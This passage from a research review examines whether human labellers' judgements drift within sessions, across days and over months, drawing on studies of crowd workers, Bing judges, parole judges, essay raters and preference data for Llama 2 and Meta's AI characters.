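The three tweet labellers in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study showed signs of labelling less attentively over time. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two of seven batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three. However, this change occurred over a whole project, not within a session. The mix of labels could also explain the longer runs, since a fully attentive labeller would produce runs averaging about 1.85 in a batch with a 60:30:10 mix.

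### A few bad sessions

Average accuracy can look steady while a few people get much worse. For CIFAR-10H, a public dataset, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with ten attention checks mixed in. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, or 0.7%. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, so such checks wouldn't catch everyone whose accuracy drops.

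The paper plots three of these sessions in detail. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. Another dropped to around 15% accuracy between images 100 and 120 and then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Other workers did well on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops.

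Mou and colleagues wanted to simulate an unreliable expert, so they chose these three because their accuracy drifted. The curves therefore illustrate drift but don't measure how common it is. Chance could also explain some of the 18 drops. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the average in the dataset, chance would produce only one or two drops this large. But less accurate workers vary more from half to half, so chance could account for several more. Counting the people who improved by more than 10 points would give a better estimate of how many drops are due to chance.

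A straight line through the session also describes sudden collapses and brief lapses poorly. An analyst who fits one slope to all raters would find almost nothing in CIFAR-10H and would miss the few sessions worth removing. In preference data, these sessions would mainly add noise, since a person who has stopped paying attention has little reason to favour one kind of response.

### Large tests of decision fatigue

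Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and changes the later ones. The best-known example concerns Israeli parole judges, whose share of favourable rulings fell from 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero before a food break. Critics have argued that the order of the cases wasn't random. If easier cases tended to come first, the share could have fallen without any change in how the judges made decisions.

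Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024), in *Hungry Professors?*, looked for the same effect in 14,658 oral law exams at the University of Lausanne, where administrators assigned the time slots more or less at random. They found no decline in grades once they accounted for the students' degree programme. Without that adjustment, grades fell by 0.0048 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, with each exam a professor heard that day. Bachelor's students earned lower grades than master's students and made up a larger share of the later exams, because the longest exam days were mostly for bachelor's courses.

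However, exam grades did rise before the lunch break, by about 0.009 per exam, even with controls for the student, professor, course and date. This is the reverse of the parole pattern, and Bergonzoli and colleagues take it as evidence against a hunger effect. It could still be a small drift of some other kind.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. In 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers mainly compared nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts during the early afternoon, when the shifts overlapped and calls from the same pool went to whichever nurse was free. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours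 on average, and the afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break.

The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to choose their own most common rating for each type of complaint more often. Neither clearly happened. In the overlap period, morning-shift nurses rated calls 0.07 points more urgent, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher. Before breaks, both differences went the other way. Andersson and colleagues report that the data favoured "no effect" by more than 22 to 1 in all four main tests.

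That ratio overstates the evidence against a small effect. It depends on how large an effect the researchers considered possible beforehand, and they allowed for differences with a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. A range that wide makes a small effect hard to distinguish from none. If they had used a standard deviation of 0.28 points, the size of effect they had planned to detect, the urgency result from the overlap period would have supported the two hypotheses about equally.

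The estimated drift, converted to a 100-point scale, is about 0.3 points for each extra hour of work, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.6. This rules out a drift as steep as Bing's among these nurses, but not a gentler one.

In the raw data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise isn't clear evidence of fatigue, because people who call at midnight may well be sicker.

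The largest dataset points the other way. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied coursework grades at a large American university. In the main sample of 10 million grades, the work that a grader marked 51st to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. Comments on the later work were also more negative and less polite, even after the researchers accounted for the score, and students complained about those grades more often. The change in tone could reflect a change in mood, and none of the other large studies measured anything similar to it.

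But the graders controlled the order. The researchers ordered the work by when each grade was last changed, so a piece moved towards the end if a grader went back to correct its mark. The pattern also held among graders whose order was unrelated to surnames, which the researchers call quasi-random, but these graders could still have left the weakest or most confusing work until last.

Surnames provide a better test. Canvas, the grading software, lists students alphabetically, so graders usually reach those with late initials last. These students got lower grades when grading was alphabetical than when it was quasi-random, and the disadvantage moved to the start of the alphabet when graders worked backwards from Z. This is good evidence that position has some effect, but the size of the effect is less clear. The paper's text gives the penalty for initials U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations,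 but the axis of the matching chart stops at 0.02, so a decimal point is probably misplaced. If the chart is right, the gap between the two ends of the alphabet is only about 0.03, and most of the 0.2 drop would reflect which work graders left until late rather than changes in the graders themselves.

Some studies of experts also report a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. Vosshenrich and colleagues studied 117,402 radiology reports and found that junior doctors' drafts differed more from the final versions as the day went on, with some recovery around lunch. Mou and colleagues took one of their drift patterns from this study. The forecast and radiology studies both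 compare judgements with an outside standard, which the Bing study couldn't do, but they are observational, and cases may be harder on busy days and late in the day.

### What exists for preference labels

No published study appears to have tested whether raters' choices in a public preference dataset shift with time on task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that there is less direct public evidence about preference ranking, especially for supportive dialogue, and that this limits what anyone can claim.

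The closest attempt is *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which proposes a way for raters to express support, opposition and uncertainty when comparing two responses. It tracked time and quality over long sessions in three groups of five annotators, each using a different method of answering. Annotators took 45.2 seconds per example with a plain choice, 52.8 with a five-point scale and 38.1 with the new method. The paper reports that quality declined less with the new method, which suggests that it declined in the other groups. But with only five people in each group, one or two who tired easily could account for the difference. A decline in quality also doesn't show whether anyone's taste changed.

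*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of writing style, comes closer to measuring taste. Two annotators marked which passages from research papers they found annoying. The passages came in random order, and 80 of them appeared twice without warning. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and about as many changed in each direction.

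The second annotator labelled the passages in two batches on different days and used the "annoying" label more often in the second batch. Among passages from 2026 papers, the rate was 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, and it was flat within each batch. The rise over the whole project could therefore easily be mistaken for growing irritation with time on task.

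## Could item order or departing raters explain drift within a session?

Labels can drift over a session even if nobody gets tired. One judgement can affect the next, and the raters still working late in a session may differ from those who have stopped.

### Contrast and assimilation

In a contrast effect, an item looks better after a bad one and worse after a good one. In assimilation, a judgement moves towards the previous one. When items come in random order, contrast produces a negative correlation between successive labels and assimilation produces a positive one. A negative correlation can also come from the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has answered "true" several times in a row starts to feel that a "false" is due.

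If two labels are equally common and successive labels have a correlation of $\rho$, each label matches the previous one with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, and the average run contains $2/(1-\rho)$ labels. The average run is therefore 2.0 labels with no correlation, 2.2 with a correlation of 0.1, and 1.8 with a correlation of −0.1.

Raters sometimes notice these effects. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them scored 250 of the texts again after four months. One said that several subjective texts in a row may have made them look for signs of objectivity in the next text and score it as more objective. That would be a contrast effect, but it is only one person's impression.

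Contrast should do less harm to preference labels than to scores. If a terrible pair of responses makes both responses in the next pair look good, the rater's choice between them stays the same. But a rater might still repeat the last side they clicked, switch sides because they have chosen "left" too often, or keep favouring the kind of response they have just chosen. (Distressing prompts may also affect later items in their own way.)

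### Evidence from crowd workers and essay raters

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing datasets with a simple regression:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{noise}$$

$Y_t$ is a worker's label for the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is the same worker's previous label, and $G_t$ is an expert's label for the current item. If workers judge each item on its merits, $\beta_1$ should be zero. For yes-or-no tasks, the team used the logistic version of this model.

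They found negative correlations in two yes-or-no tasks, one asking whether one sentence followed from another and the other asking which of two events happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, $\beta_1$ was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. On the events task, a worker with a 50% chance of answering yes after a no would have a 36% chance of answering yes after a yes. Each batch had only 10 or 20 items, and its ten workers saw them in the same order, so there were fewer independent sequences than the number of labels suggests.

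Scores for machine translations showed assimilation instead. Workers rated how well each translation preserved the original meaning, using a 100-point slider that started in the middle. For good workers, a score one standard deviation higher on the previous sentence went with a score 0.03 standard deviations higher on the current one. For workers whose scores failed the quality checks, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations.

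The figure for good workers is probably too low. For this task, the regression used the average worker's score in place of an expert's, and everyone working on a batch saw the sentences in the same order, so the average already contained some of the assimilation. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, sentences scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring sentence than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced this difference to 0.12. Averaging would have reduced it much more if each worker had seen the sentences in a different order.

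The strongest evidence of assimilation among trained raters comes from exam marking. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 short English essays in a Chinese college entrance exam. The raters worked for five days in a row, and a computer assigned them essays at random. Each essay was worth 20 points, and scores of 16 or more counted as high.

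The researchers tested whether the share of high scores among a rater's previous nine predicted the next score, after accounting for the student's results on other parts of the exam. An essay received 1.79 points more when all nine previous scores were high than when none were. Nine high scores in a row were very rare, but an essay still received about 0.6 points more (13% of a standard deviation) when four of the nine were high than when only one was. The effect ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points across raters, and it was weaker among experienced raters and those who agreed more with their colleagues.

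Earlier essay experiments had mostly found contrast. Zhao and colleagues point out that these often used untrained raters and only a few essays, while the exam raters marked many similar essays at an exhausting pace. They suggest that people working almost automatically are more likely to repeat themselves than to compare each essay carefully with the last.

However, some of the measured effect could be rater state. If a rater is generous for an hour, high scores will cluster in that hour even if no essay affects the next one's score. The model gave each rater a constant baseline, so it would count this clustering as assimilation. A better predictor would be the scores *other* raters gave the previous nine essays. The computer distributed essays at random, so the quality of those nine should be unrelated to the rater's mood, and any effect on the next score would have to come from the sequence.

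### An effect that settles early

Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges at Bing and found that a judge's later labels in a session tended to resemble the first. After a first label of "bad", judges used "bad" 9% more often than usual for the rest of the session and "perfect" 14% less often. After a first label of "perfect", they used "perfect" 47% more often.

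Lasting differences between judges could explain much of this, since a generous judge will often say "perfect" both early and late in a session. The timing is better evidence, because lasting generosity would make matches equally common at every position. Instead, the second label was the most likely to match the first, and matches became less likely with each later label until they fell to chance level some time after the tenth.

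Studies disagree on the direction and duration of the effect. The Bing paper describes an experiment in which other researchers controlled the quality of the first 20 documents a judge saw. Good early documents lowered the scores of the next 28, and bad ones raised them. So contrast can last well beyond ten items, at least after a long run of unusually good or bad ones.

Anchoring on the first label doesn't create an average trend if the items are in random order. High first labels pull later ones up, low first labels pull them down, and these effects cancel out over many sessions. A trend appears if raters tend to start too low or too high, perhaps because they are cautious until they have seen more items. That trend should flatten once they settle in, whereas a trend caused by accumulating fatigue should continue.

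Suppose judges start a session 2 points below their usual level and close 30% of the remaining gap with each label. The table compares this with a steady rise of 0.013 points per label, the rate measured at Bing.

| Label in the session | Rise since the first label if judges are settling in | Rise since the first label if fatigue is accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
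| 50 | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.29 |

Fitting a straight line would hide the difference between settling in and fatigue. In sessions of 50 labels, the best line through the settling curve rises by 0.014 points per label, almost exactly the Bing figure. In sessions of 100 labels, it rises by only 0.004. Settling in could account for much of Bing's drift if sessions were short, but for less if they were long. Dropping the first ten labels of each session would be an easy check, since that would remove almost all of the settling and leave most of the fatigue.

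The machine translation scores also fit a pattern of raters settling in early. Among good workers, the effect of the previous score on the next one fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think workers were getting used to the task and working out how to use the scale. Among rejected workers, the effect didn't fade and was largest in the last third, at 0.225.

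If the correlation between successive labels grows, that may itself be a sign of fatigue. Among the Setswana tweet labellers, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, mainly for two of the three people. Agreement also fell most steeply in those batches. At Bing, the evidence that scores narrowed was a shrinking gap between consecutive scores. Judges may have used less of the scale, or each score may have stayed closer to the one before.

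### When raters leave

Suppose a careful rater picks the better response 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time, and neither rate changes during the session. Both judge 50 pairs, and then one of them may stop while the other continues to 100.

| Who stops after 50 pairs | Average accuracy, pairs 1–50 | Average accuracy, pairs 51–100 | Change in anyone who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
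| Nobody | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| The careless rater | 75% | 90% | 0 |
| The careful rater | 75% | 60% | 0 |

The average rises or falls by 15 points even though neither rater has changed. Comparing each rater's later labels with their own earlier ones removes the false trend. In a regression, this means giving each rater a separate baseline, as the Bing analysis did.

Weaker raters do leave real projects, which makes late labels look better and could hide some fatigue. Many of the image workers who knew they had fallen short of a 96% accuracy threshold left the task, and Bing's platform can block judges whose labels fall below a quality threshold.

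A separate baseline for each rater isn't always enough, because the same person has good and bad days. If someone is 90% accurate on good days and 60% accurate on bad ones, and stops early on bad days, their late labels will look better than their early ones, just as in the table. Giving each session its own baseline solves this, because late labels are then compared only with earlier ones from the same session.

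Even that comparison can't show how the people who left would have done if they had stayed. If raters stop as soon as they feel tired, the late labels come mostly from people who aren't tired yet, and the analysis will underestimate how much fatigue would affect workers on a fixed shift.

### The parole judges

The dispute over Israeli parole decisions shows how hard it is to rule out these explanations. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell to nearly zero by the end of a session and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges became mentally depleted and took the easier option of refusing or postponing the request.

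This reading depends on the order of the cases. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody could have arranged the order to produce the pattern. The order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see how earlier cases had gone. The judges chose when to take a break, but they did so without knowing the details of the next case. The decline also remained after they controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonment, time served and access to a rehabilitation programme.

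Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and replied that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was still as large.

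Glöckner also showed by simulation that the share of favourable rulings can fall within a session even when cases come in random order and the judge is perfectly consistent. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who doesn't want to start a long case just before lunch will tend to leave the likely favourable ones until after the break. In the simulation, postponing these cases made the share of favourable rulings fall steeply towards the end of a session and raised it at the start of the next.

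With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases in the simulation would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fitted would be favourable. But those figures imply that the simulated case lengths had a standard deviation of about 2 minutes, while in the real data it was about 5 minutes. With a normal distribution that wide, about 27% of the cases that fitted would be favourable, so the artefact would be much weaker. Glöckner got similar results from a more realistic, skewed distribution. The explanation also requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Without any foresight, the decline appeared only when he added two features of the original study: a correlation between successive rulings and the removal of the last 5% of cases in each session.

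Two researchers from the original study later revisited the question with new data from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings and kept the cases at the end of each session. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to around 30%. After controls, each additional case since the last break lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases.

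The new data support part of the objection, since prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer. However, the other 11 characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked were unrelated to position, and the decline remained after they controlled for whether each prisoner had a lawyer and which prison the prisoner came from. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order at random, which differs from the earlier account that the order depended on when lawyers arrived.

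A later position probably lowers a prisoner's chances, but by much less than the original graph suggests. It's still unclear why, because the judges chose their own breaks. Fatigue, hunger, mood and some remaining effect of planning could all contribute.

Preference raters could produce a similar artefact if their software lets them skip items. Someone with five minutes left before lunch might put off comparing two very long responses. Short pairs would then collect at the end of sessions and long ones at the start, even if the software had shuffled the pairs.

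### Tests for each explanation

Giving each rater a different random order keeps the item mix from changing systematically with position. It also turns contrast and assimilation effects into noise that mostly averages out across raters. Randomization works only if raters must judge items in the assigned order, or if the software records every skipped item so that an analyst can use the assigned order instead of the final one.

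To measure the influence of the previous choice, an analyst can add a term to the choice model:

$$\log\frac{P_t(\text{left})}{P_t(\text{right})} = \alpha_t\,\Delta u + \beta_t + \gamma_t\,\Delta z + \lambda_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is 1 if the rater chose left last time and −1 if they chose right. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and no overall preference for either side, a rater repeats the last side on 55% of evenly matched pairs. A negative $\lambda$ means the rater tends to alternate. To look for carry-over in taste, $c_{t-1}$ can instead record whether the last chosen response was the warmer one, and be multiplied by the difference in warmth in the current pair.

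If adding this term removes the drift, the cause may be sequence effects or a slow change in the rater, since both make neighbouring choices alike. Replacing the previous choice with the known features of the previous *pair* avoids this ambiguity, because a random order makes those features unrelated to the rater's state. Letting $\lambda_t$ vary with time on task would show whether raters repeat themselves more as the session goes on.

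Giving each short session its own baseline creates a negative correlation between successive labels even if they are independent, because a label above the session average leaves the others slightly below it on average. In a session of 20 labels, this correlation is about −0.05.

Randomly assigning break times tests fatigue more directly. A project could give a random half of its raters a break after 40 items and the other half a break after 80, then compare the two groups on items 51 to 80. Starting the comparison at item 51 allows the first group ten items to settle in again after its break. If fatigue caused the drift, that group's labels should have moved back towards their early level. Neither item order nor ordinary departures would produce this difference, as long as similar numbers and kinds of people quit in both groups.

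## Why do labels change over the day, the week and the months?

Bing's search ratings rose and fell over the day and the week by more than they drifted within a typical session. Preference labels have also changed over months, more likely because of changes in the task than in the raters. Over time, the responses they compare usually come from newer and better models, and developers revise the rating rules.

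### Hours and weekdays

Thomas and colleagues averaged Bing judges' scores for each hour of the day, using the judges' local time. On the 100-point scale, the averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it. Judges were harshest between 2 and 6 a.m. and most generous in the morning and early afternoon.

Most of the swing across the day seems to happen within individual judges, because a model that gave each judge a separate baseline still found an effect of up to almost six points. Without separate baselines, a change in who was working could also explain the swing, since the middle half of the judges had baselines spread over 15 points. Differences between the pages are harder to rule out, because the analysis compared whatever pages judges happened to score at each hour rather than the same pages at different hours.

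Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one cause. They cite research in which people smiled more during the day and much less if they were awake overnight. Cheerfulness on Twitter followed a similar pattern, except that it was higher in the evening. Fatigue is another possible cause.

Average scores by day of the week ranged from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it. American judges gave sharply higher scores at weekends, Chinese judges showed a smaller increase, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays. These differences look more like the effect of local working habits than of a weekly rhythm that everyone shares. However, about 20 regions and seven days make about 140 averages, and a few of those would look odd by chance.

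These swings could distort a comparison between two versions of a search engine. If judges scored the old version at 3 a.m. and the new one at noon, the new one would have an advantage that could exceed any real improvement. This can happen by accident, because teams often score the old version first.

A general change in how generous raters are would mostly cancel out in preference labels, but a change in their taste could still distort a comparison between win rates from different dates. Suppose one model beats a baseline 55% of the time in March and its successor beats the same baseline 58% of the time in April. If both models are warmer than the baseline, a rise of 0.12 in the raters' taste for warmth (in log-odds, as in the choice model above) would produce the whole gain.

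Exam scores can be checked for accuracy, unlike Bing's averages. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied 1,329 people who scored short written answers in American school tests on a scale from 0 to 2. About 5% of the answers already had an expert's score, and the raters didn't know which ones. Across 644,670 of these checks, raters' scores differed from the expert's by 0.15 points on average. The difference was 0.012 points larger for evening-shift raters (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023), or roughly one extra one-point error in every 83 answers.

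Palermo thinks evening raters may have been more tired, especially if scoring was their second job. But evening shifts were also shorter (3.75 hours against 6.5), which gave people less practice, and raters chose their own shifts. Adding shift and location to the model didn't improve its fit. The evidence for a time-of-day effect is therefore weak, and any effect is tiny.

In the same data, raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate as they spent more days on the job, although individuals varied. Supervisors were monitoring the hidden checks and correcting raters who made mistakes, so the result describes a closely managed workforce. It is also weak evidence about whether scores drifted up or down. If all raters become slightly more generous, some scores that were too low become correct and some correct ones become too high, so the average distance from the expert's scores may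 hardly change.

### When many raters move together

In April 2021, a Bing quality metric that usually varied by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The drop came from a few days of labels, especially those from judges in a few countries. The judging system and the workload hadn't changed, and the team knew of no change to the ranking algorithm that could explain so large a drop. A major religious festival had just begun, and the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe it. When the team collected another set of labels, the scores returned to normal.

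Thomas and colleagues think tired or hungry judges are a plausible explanation, but say they will never know without interviewing them.

Ordinary bad days couldn't have caused a drop this large. Suppose each rater's scores on a given day move partly with everyone else's and partly on their own. With $n$ raters, the variance of the daily average is

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{n}$$

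If 400 judges each had good and bad days with a standard deviation of 3 points, and these were unrelated, the average would move by only about $3/\sqrt{400} = 0.15$ points. Adding judges reduces the effect of this independent variation on the average, but not the effect of variation they share. A drop of 1.5 points therefore needs a cause that affects many labels at once.

*Synchrony* here means that many raters' labels shift in the same direction at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect it if strain spread through a workforce that shares a schedule and working conditions. The festival is the closest thing to an observed case, although it involved search ratings rather than preference labels.

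Even the drop in scores during the festival could also have another explanation, because a holiday changes who is at work. If stand-ins whose baselines were 15 points lower had provided a tenth of the usual labels, the average would have dropped by 1.5 points without anyone's judgement changing. The relabelling showed that the search results hadn't got worse, but it can't show whether the scores fell because judges were hungry or because some of the usual judges were away. Comparing each judge's scores with their own from the week before would help separate these explanations.

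A rule change that applies to all raters also makes their labels shift at the same time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Emoji use rose so sharply in versions 11 and 12 that responses looked templated. Meta then changed its annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell back over the next three versions.

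If the new guidelines told annotators to penalise excess emojis, everyone who followed them would have started rejecting emoji-heavy responses at about the same time. In the choice model, this would be a sudden fall in $\gamma_t$, the taste for a feature, here the number of emojis. Strain that made raters favour warm responses would be a sudden rise in $\gamma_t$ for warmth. In both cases, the labels would show a change point shared by many raters.

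How long a shift lasts can help show whether it came from the raters' state or from a rule change. Bing's scores returned to normal after the festival without any intervention, whereas the effect of a rule change should last until the rule changes again. But duration can only be judged afterwards, and the effect of lasting strain wouldn't fade either, so a dated record of guideline changes is more useful.

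One person's labels can also jump between dates for reasons other than tiredness. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the annotator whose "annoying" rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first, and knowing the early results could have made them more alert to annoying passages. The team points out that passages came in random order, so a jump like this should affect every group of passages alike. Comparisons between groups are therefore safer than the overall rate.

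### Months of improving models

The preference labels Meta collected for its 2023 Llama 2 chat model are an early example of slow drift. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters chose the better response and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Over those weeks, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell.

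Meta attributed the change in its labels to improvements in the models. Each new batch used responses from more recent versions of Llama 2, and choosing between two good answers is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one. An analyst who had only the labels might conclude instead that the raters were getting tired.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because choices depend on the product $\alpha\,\Delta u$, the rater's discrimination times the gap in quality. Suppose the rater perceives this product plus logistic noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The rater reports a near-tie when the size of the perceived difference is below 0.5 and a strong preference when it is above 2. These cut-offs are invented, but the point holds for any others.

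| What changes | Better response chosen | Near-ties | Strong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 16% | 38% |
| Raters' discrimination halves | 67% | 22% | 28% |
| The quality gap halves | 67% | 22% | 28% |

The last two rows are identical, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't separate them. A reward model's agreement with raters is also hard to interpret. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs with a significantly better response, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. As near-ties became more common, its overall agreement would have tended to fall even if the raters remained just as careful.

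Meta's explanation is probably right, but other things changed along with the models. Meta told annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The average comparison grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008, so people had almost twice as much to read, which could be tiring. New annotators kept joining, and the weekly total rose from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

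Comparing newcomers with veterans could have tested for long-term fatigue, since someone who joined in week 12 hadn't accumulated 11 weeks of it. If both groups called the same week's pairs near-ties equally often, long-term fatigue would be an unlikely cause. Giving later raters some pairs from the first week, as anchor items, would have been a more direct test.

In their report on Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models, each on all the preference data up to a certain date in 2024, and tested every model on batches from four dates. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators who judged the last responses in finished conversations. Random guessing would agree with them 50% of the time.

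| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models did poorly on batches later than their training data. They did even worse for annotators who chatted with the characters themselves, with 50% to 55% agreement on future batches.

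The September model's performance dropped sharply and then levelled off, with about equal results on October's and December's batches. This suggests that each batch had its own characteristics, such as the models that wrote the responses, the characters in the conversations or the questions put to annotators. If annotators' preferences had drifted steadily, the model should have done worse on December's batch than on October's.

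In the first column, training on later labels didn't make the reward models worse at predicting the September ones. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the batches don't contradict each other. They credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent and changing them as little as possible.

That is reasonable evidence against a large reversal of taste, but it doesn't rule out a shift. These reward models started from a language model with 70 billion parameters, which can probably distinguish September responses from December ones by their style. A reward model could then learn opposite preferences for September-style and December-style pairs without losing accuracy on either. Researchers could detect the contradiction only by having raters judge the same pairs at both times.

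### Three students and 3,565 tweets

The most detailed public record of labelling over a whole project comes from Abdulmumin and colleagues' study of Setswana tweets. Three undergraduates, all native speakers, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

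The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would use all $k$ labels equally often:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The steepest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The project's overall kappa of 0.76, "excellent" by the usual convention, does not show the decline.

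The longer runs of identical labels came mainly in these later batches, and the team sees both changes as signs of falling engagement. Measurable features of the tweets explained little. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and language-detection software's confidence that a tweet was in Setswana made no difference.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

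| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context, with similar energy and similar readings of borderline cases. They also point to the university calendar. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks, the fifth coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester preparations. Busy students spread their work over more days, so the time between their labels grew.

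The top row of the table is hard to explain if the three students worked independently. If a label takes 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, two people who start a batch together and work at their own pace will typically be a minute apart after about 18 tweets. Yet all three students labelled 901 tweets, a quarter of the dataset, within a minute of one another. They must have coordinated their pace somehow, perhaps by sitting together and moving on when everyone was ready.

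The software didn't show the students each other's labels, but they could still have talked to each other. A kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for this task, since the team says the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous in Setswana political commentary.

The rest of the table supports this suspicion. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap between labels exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. Working side by side would produce this sudden drop. If shared energy or mood produced the agreement, kappa should be almost as high for tweets labelled ten minutes apart as for tweets labelled 30 seconds apart, because people's states don't change much in ten minutes.

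Timing is also confounded with batch, since the average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last. The 2,000 tweets in batches 4 to 7 have an average kappa of about 0.67, and the 2,148 tweets with gaps of over a day have a kappa of 0.65. These may be largely the same tweets, in which case the timing result mostly repeats the finding that later batches had lower agreement. The early batches may also have been easier in ways that length and language detection don't capture, such as containing less irony.

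The timing wasn't assigned at random, so the study can't show that labelling at the same time improves agreement. The team expects much higher agreement on the same tweets under better scheduling. An easy test would be to take a few hundred tweets and randomly assign half to be labelled in the same hour and half on different days, while keeping the annotators apart.

The decline is real and large, and some of it may well be fatigue. But it isn't the pattern described in the 2026 hypothesis, because all three students could have shifted in the same way without agreeing any less.

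### Changed minds and unstable answers

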